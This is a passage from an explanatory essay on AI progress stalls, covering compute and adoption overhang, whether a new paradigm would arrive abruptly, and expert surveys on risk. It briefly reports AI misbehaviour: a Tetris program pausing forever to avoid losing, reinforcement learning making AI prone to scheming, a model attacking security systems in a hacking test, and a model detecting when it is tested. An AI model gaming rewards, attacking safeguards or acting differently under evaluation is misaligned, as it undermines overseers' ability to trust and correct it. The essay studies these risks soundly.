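- **Sudden spending.** After a breakthrough, developers could raise their budgets as well. Companies did this in 2015. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in a year. Building a very large data centre takes about two years, so a company can't turn money into computing power at once unless it can rent or divert existing chips.

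The gains from these sources multiply. After a five-year stall with steady chip purchases, a developer that used ten times its earlier share of a chip stock 15 times as large would have 150 times as much computing power for its next training run. That is about three years of present growth in one step, compared with 1.2 years in the table. The tenfold increase in share is hypothetical, but a company that believed it had found the way out of a plateau would have strong reason to try it.

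Even so, if resources grow no faster during a stall than before it, they can at most bring AI back to where it would have been without the stall. After a restart, AI could exceed the old trend only if the new method were better than the one it replaced, or if developers spent money they would not otherwise have spent.

### Whether early progress makes later progress safer

In a 2023 online exchange, Paul Christiano argued that if stalls allow faster progress later, steady progress should leave less room for it. He supposed that making AI look a year more advanced now might bring the final date forward by only half a year, because growth in investment, chips and the number of trained people can't speed up as much. The world would lose a year of early time but gain half a year near the end, when he thinks safety research is much more useful. If time near the end is twice as useful, the gain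 and loss cancel out.

Each year of a stall would delay the most dangerous systems by only about six months, and it would shorten by six months the later period in which researchers can study nearly dangerous systems. In Christiano's example, a stall that comes too early would gain nothing.

He didn't think the argument still justified hurrying. He wished GPT-3, released in 2020, had existed by 2010, because the field might then have reached its 2023 abilities by about 2018 and would have been scaling up more slowly. He thought faster progress became harmful on balance at around GPT-3. In 2023 he thought it was still harmful, though less so than people who ignore overhang believe, and he considered it fairly likely that he would later judge even that year's progress to have been beneficial. If he was right in 2023, a stall would be beneficial now that AI is more advanced, but it would provide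 less useful time than its length suggests.

Christiano also thought that the size of the effect depends on what is missing. Some improvements, such as training models on people's ratings or having them reason step by step, need little preparation, so someone would soon have made them anyway. A plateau caused by one missing trick of this kind could end very abruptly, while one that required new kinds of factory to end would end with more warning.

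Others in the exchange were less sure that progress works this way. A researcher from AI Impacts reported that its preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies showed no sign that a large advance slows later progress. If that holds up, speeding up progress now wouldn't slow it later, and a stall might not lead to much catch-up. The dataset was small and covered only technologies that weren't slowing down, so it provides little evidence about recovery from a plateau.

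### When the next system has somewhere to go

Leicht also describes an overhang of adoption, which could build up during a plateau alongside computing power. When ChatGPT came out, few organisations depended on language models and users hadn't yet given them much sensitive data, so outages and leaks did little damage. Almost two years later, businesses were only beginning to adopt the technology widely. By the end of a long plateau, hospitals, banks and government offices might use AI in their daily work, and the first version of a new kind of system could replace the older AI before anyone had found the new system's faults.

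This overhang would grow regardless of what caused the stall, because people would keep connecting existing models to email, payments and industrial equipment. The AI winters are a poor guide here, because few people used AI in 1980, and nobody could install a new expert system everywhere by changing a line of code.

Part of the problem exists already, since a business can often switch to a newer model on the day of its release. After a plateau, more would depend on the switch, and years of reliable service from the old models might have led people to trust the new one too. A system built on different principles might not work with the connections built for the old models, which would slow its adoption. If it did work with them, the remaining delay would be whatever testing businesses insisted on. During the stall, they could agree to run any new kind of system alongside the old one for several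 months before giving it the same access.

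## What experts expect from a new approach to AI

Businesses will have time to test a new kind of AI only if it arrives gradually. Nobody can run experiments on a method that doesn't exist yet, so the main evidence is expert opinion, which is weak. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same. Toby Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred. The experts' reasons are more useful than their dates because other people can check some of the reasons.

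### Do language models need replacing?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* reports that LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still come from deep learning, while the psychologist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else.

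The AAAI survey, in which 76% of researchers doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, seems to support LeCun. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* notes that 67% of the 475 respondents were academics and 19% worked in companies. Academics see fewer of the companies' unpublished results, but they also have a smaller financial stake in scaling. The survey accompanied a report that 24 experienced researchers worked on from summer 2024 to spring 2025, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that these researchers thought current systems planned poorly over long periods, could not learn continuously and lacked a structured memory of past events.

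The headline of Landymore's *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* calls scaling a dead end, which overstates the survey's findings. A researcher could doubt that scaling will reach AGI and still expect it to produce better models for many years.

The results of 2026 are evidence against the view that scaling would stop improving models soon after the survey. On Epoch's index, the best model of November 2026 is more than a year and a half of ordinary progress ahead of GPT-5, which came out a few months after the survey. But the results don't refute the 76%, because METR still found that models did badly on some open-ended work, and part of the gain came from much more reinforcement learning, which a respondent in early 2025 might not have counted as scaling up a current approach.

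Even if AGI does need a new method, the method could come soon. An Astral Codex Ten post estimates the wait from Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. Language models date from about 2017 and modern deep learning from about 2010, so the median wait would be nine years for another advance as big as language models and sixteen for one as big as deep learning. The post gives a 25% chance of the first within three years and of the second within five. These figures fit the formula *t*/(*T* + *t*) for the chance of another advance within *t* years if the last came *T* years ago.

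| Years from 2026 | Chance of an advance as big as language models (*T* = 9) | Chance of an advance as big as deep learning (*T* = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 16% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 10 | 53% | 38% |
| 20 | 69% | 56% |
| 50 | 85% | 76% |

The rule uses no information about AI except two dates, which someone had to choose. The next big advance might not be the right one either, and AGI might need several. But far more people work on AI now than in 2010, which could shorten the wait. Still, the table is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that if AGI needs a new paradigm, it won't arrive in their lifetime.

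It also suggests that many stalls would be too short for much preparation. If safety research removes 5% of the remaining danger a year, it removes 37% in nine years but only 14% in three. Astral Codex Ten expects an even shorter delay, in which companies would spend a few confused months trying ideas they already had and scaling would then resume where it had stopped. This assumes that one of those ideas works, but people have tried for decades to work out the brain's learning algorithm without success.

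### One idea and very little computing power

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, makes the most detailed case that a new method would arrive abruptly. ("Foom" is slang for AI going quickly from unimpressive to superintelligent.) He believes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack, and that developers make up for this with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

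His evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its outer layer, has about 100 million repeating units, which he thinks all run roughly the same learning algorithm. The instructions for the whole brain fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this same brain design invented farming, science and computers. So a very general learning algorithm exists, and nobody understands it yet.

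Byrnes guesses that someone who found this algorithm could train a human-level AI with a thousandth of the computing power used for language models in 2022. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so training the new AI would take about 2 × 10²². Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need a little over three weeks, which is close to his guess of a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford such a run.

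He also expects little warning. Once the new method does anything that looks like a step towards AGI, he thinks another 0 to 30 person-years of research would take it to superintelligence, compared with millions in *AI 2027*. He thinks this would take two years at most, and doesn't rule out that it could happen within a single training run. The developers would have little reason to sell early versions, since they wouldn't need money for chips and could use their time to improve the system instead.

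If Byrnes is right, many of the preparations that governments could make during a stall would be ineffective. Knowing where every large data centre is, for example, would do little to help inspectors find ten chips in an office. But the chips that accumulated during the stall would still matter, because he expects there to be enough to run hundreds of millions of copies of the new AI.

One objection is that somebody would have found such a profitable idea by now. Byrnes concedes that very lucrative technologies rarely appear suddenly when they could have existed years earlier, but he cites wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also uses the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that people hadn't solved despite a million-dollar prize, to illustrate that a short solution can take a very long time to find.

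### Why the first version might be bad and expensive

Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who replied to Byrnes, expects a weak version of any new method to come first. He thinks people would combine it with language models or train it partly on human text to make it useful sooner, and would run it on huge clusters before anyone knew how to run it with less hardware. He expects that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody will have used a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research.

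Byrnes replies that a gradual arrival needs a bottleneck that keeps the system from becoming superintelligent even after hundreds of person-years of work, but lets it do impressive things in the meantime. He can't see what that would be. Greenblatt thinks the bottleneck is efficiency, because the first version might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and closing that gap would take a while.

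Byrnes and Greenblatt interpret the example of AlphaZero differently. This Google DeepMind program learned Go and chess only by playing against itself. Byrnes stresses how little extra work it took to get from the level of a skilled player to far beyond any human. Greenblatt estimates that this jump takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power, if developers adapt the system properly at each scale. He adds that chess and Go programs took many years to get through the human range.

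At the present growth rate of fivefold a year, a 30-fold increase takes about two years and a 300-fold increase three and a half, which would give some warning. After a long stall, however, a developer might already own the chips. In the earlier example, a five-year stall ended with a 150-fold jump in computing power for the next training run, which would cover most of Greenblatt's range in one step. He accepts that scaling would be fast if the data centres built for language models were still available. So his case for a gradual arrival is stronger for a method found next year than for one found after a decade of flat capabilities, at least if companies had kept buying chips.

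In 2025 Greenblatt put about 3% on Byrnes's extreme case, in which a small team with fewer than 32 H100s or their equivalent goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gave about 10% to a less extreme case, a sudden jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. He also thought the enormous investment in AI favored his view over Byrnes's by about two to one, because he would expect such investment if progress were gradual but not if Byrnes were right. That evidence would lower a 50% credence in Byrnes's story only to 33%.

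### What language models needed

The history of deep learning might show which of them is right. In the discussion under Byrnes's 2023 essay, one participant said that deep learning had developed quickly but through many small improvements, such as better ways to start and adjust the training. If brain-like AI followed the same pattern, it would take off quickly but not overnight.

Measurements have made this story less convincing. Researchers had estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed key innovations from those years one at a time in small experiments. These innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and the team estimated that others in the literature added less than another tenfold. Together they account for less than a 100-fold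 gain, which leaves at least a 220-fold gain unexplained.

The explanation seems to be that a few ideas help more at larger scale. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary by the same team, attributes most of the gains to such innovations. The main one is the transformer, the network design behind present language models, which began replacing older designs in 2017. Suppose its advantage over them is ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. A method that compares old and new systems would then record a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those years, even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

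Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and attributed 80 to 90% of the performance differences among the best models to training compute. Developers' own techniques mattered much more for smaller models.

These findings support Greenblatt's view of computing power, since nobody has reached the frontier without a great deal of it. They also support Byrnes's view of ideas, since a few big ones produced most of the gains that people credit to algorithms. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes estimates that all the improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to perhaps a tenfold gain, excluding the transformer and one correction to how developers sized their training runs. He infers that people quickly get close to the limit of a new method. He calls this weak evidence and says he has never trained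 a language model.

As a sanity check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2, a 2019 language model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat about $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that the saving breaks down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better algorithms, 2.5 from fitting the software to the chips and 8 from better data. He doesn't expect data to play this role in a brain-like system, so there would be one fewer slow process between the first version and a good one.

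The price of running a model of a given quality has fallen quickly, and in the same essay Byrnes attributes most of the drop to developers training small models on the output of ever better large ones. If the large models stopped improving, the small ones would eventually have nothing new to copy. Prices would then fall more slowly, which would reduce both the overhang that builds up during a stall and the spread of cheap, dangerous systems.

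### Would safety work carry over?

Leicht warned that a new paradigm could bring different risks, and Byrnes has a specific one in mind. His *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) argues that language models are fairly well behaved because they get most of their abilities by imitating human writing, and pick up human habits along the way. He gives a partly invented example of a hard mathematical proof. A random network would produce it with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a model trained on text with probability 0.1%, and the same model after reinforcement learning with probability 30%. Measured in powers of ten, learning from text accounts for about 95% of the improvement.

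A brain-like AI would learn from people differently. Byrnes describes someone without social instincts watching a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns that queueing gets you ice cream but doesn't acquire any wish to queue, let alone to queue fairly. Such an AI would get its wishes from a reward function, which is code that scores its behaviour, and programmers often reward the wrong thing. One game-playing program paused Tetris forever so that it would never lose. Byrnes expects that, without new alignment techniques, a brain-like AI would be nice only as long as that served its goals. Single-minded maximisers, which Leicht thought deep learning had made less relevant, would then be relevant again.

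Greenblatt doubts that developers would give up imitation, since nearly every method can combine it with some reinforcement learning, and the combination would probably work better. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning makes AI more competent but also more prone to scheming, though experience with language models has been less gloomy than his view might suggest. In OpenAI's hacking test, Astra never attacked the surrounding security systems, while its predecessor often did. This is only modest reassurance, because Astra can often tell that it is being tested.

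AI built on a new approach might also lack readable reasoning from the start. Current models write out their reasoning in human language before they answer, and developers monitor it. Ord considers this an extraordinary and unexpected safety advantage, and thinks research that made AI reasoning unreadable in exchange for better performance could be among the most harmful ever done.

This affects *k*, the rate at which safety research reduces the later danger. Byrnes thinks that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance treat language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence. If he is right, and only the other 5% do anything useful for the system that ends the stall, a *k* of 5% a year would fall to 0.25%, well under the 0.9% at which waiting starts to lower long-run risk in the worked example.

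This is too pessimistic, because secure data centres, competent regulators and vaccine stockpiles would be useful whatever the AI was like. A visible stall would also persuade many safety researchers to study alternatives, and Byrnes points out that they can study brains now. But it would persuade capability researchers to look for alternatives too. In 2023 he thought that a pause in scaling language models would probably speed up the search for better algorithms, and would do harm if those algorithms were the route to transformative AI. A stall could redirect researchers in the same way. He would still much prefer AGI to come later, because alignment research is making progress but is nowhere near ready.

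### If AI systems look for the way out

In earlier stalls, people had to find the next method by themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, and people still supervise the work. A company that had stopped making progress would have strong reason to use its agents to look for a new method. According to a post reprinted above Naam's essay, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that models able to do AI research are OpenAI's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of models that sell.

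Naam doubts that even fully automated research would lead to runaway progress, because ideas get harder to find and each step takes more resources than the last. Better AI may be needed just to keep up the present pace. Ord suggests that coding may not be the bottleneck, since research also involves choosing which experiments to run and inventing new designs, and he thinks current systems haven't shown that they can do this.

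If AI progress stalled for lack of ideas, that would be evidence for Naam and Ord's view, since the stall would have happened while AI systems were already leading a quarter of the research at one of the best laboratories. AI systems would presumably help more if progress stalled for lack of money or computing power, because the task would then be to get more out of the same chips, and a computer can check the result.

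If AI does shorten the stall, whether that is bad depends on whether AI also speeds up safety research. The table uses the earlier example of a 20-year stall, with a 20% step risk at the start, a hazard of 0.2% a year during the stall, and human safety research that removes 5% of the remaining danger each year.

| Effect of AI researchers | Length of stall | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 11.3% |
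| Capability and safety research both twice as fast | 10 years | 9.5% |
| Only capability research twice as fast | 10 years | 14.2% |
| Capability and safety research both four times as fast | 5 years | 8.6% |
| Only capability research four times as fast | 5 years | 16.7% |

If AI speeds up safety and capability research equally, researchers learn as much before progress resumes, and the world spends less time exposed to existing systems. If it speeds up only capability research, much of the benefit of the stall disappears, though in this example some always remains. Ord worries about the second case because programming may speed up more than alignment or governance. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are some evidence that safety work can speed up too. Byrnes expects little such help after the breakthrough. He thinks that by the time a new kind of AI was good enough to do alignment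 research, inventing superintelligence would be much easier for it.

### What larger groups of experts say

In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024). One question asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. That assumption makes the question especially relevant here, because a plateau would also slow all projects.

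| Preferred pace | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Opinion was almost evenly split, with 35% preferring slower progress and 38% faster. Only 5% chose the option closest to a stall. But the respondents were considering humanity's future in general, including cures and prosperity, so someone could prefer faster progress and still believe it raised the risk of catastrophe. The five-year period is also short compared with the stalls that matter here, and the researchers answered before AI agents had broken into anyone's systems.

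For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to work out why. The "concerned" participants were all experts in the subject, and the "skeptical" ones were mainly superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. Weeks of discussion hardly changed either group's views.

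The concerned and skeptical groups nearly agreed about the risk over 1,000 years. When asked whether AI would do humanity severe harm, through extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being, the concerned group gave a median of 40% and the skeptics gave 30%. Part of the change comes from this question's broader list of harms, since a miserable but living population doesn't count as an existential catastrophe. People may also be bad at thinking about a thousand years.

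Even so, the skeptics' two answers are hard to explain by the definition alone. A 30% risk spread evenly over 1,000 years is about 0.036% a year, or 2.7% by 2100, which is more than twenty times their estimate for existential catastrophe by then. They seem to have expected most of the danger to come later, when AI is more powerful or people depend on it more. For them, a twenty-year stall would mostly postpone a danger they already place after 2100, and any reassurance would have to come from what people do with the extra time.
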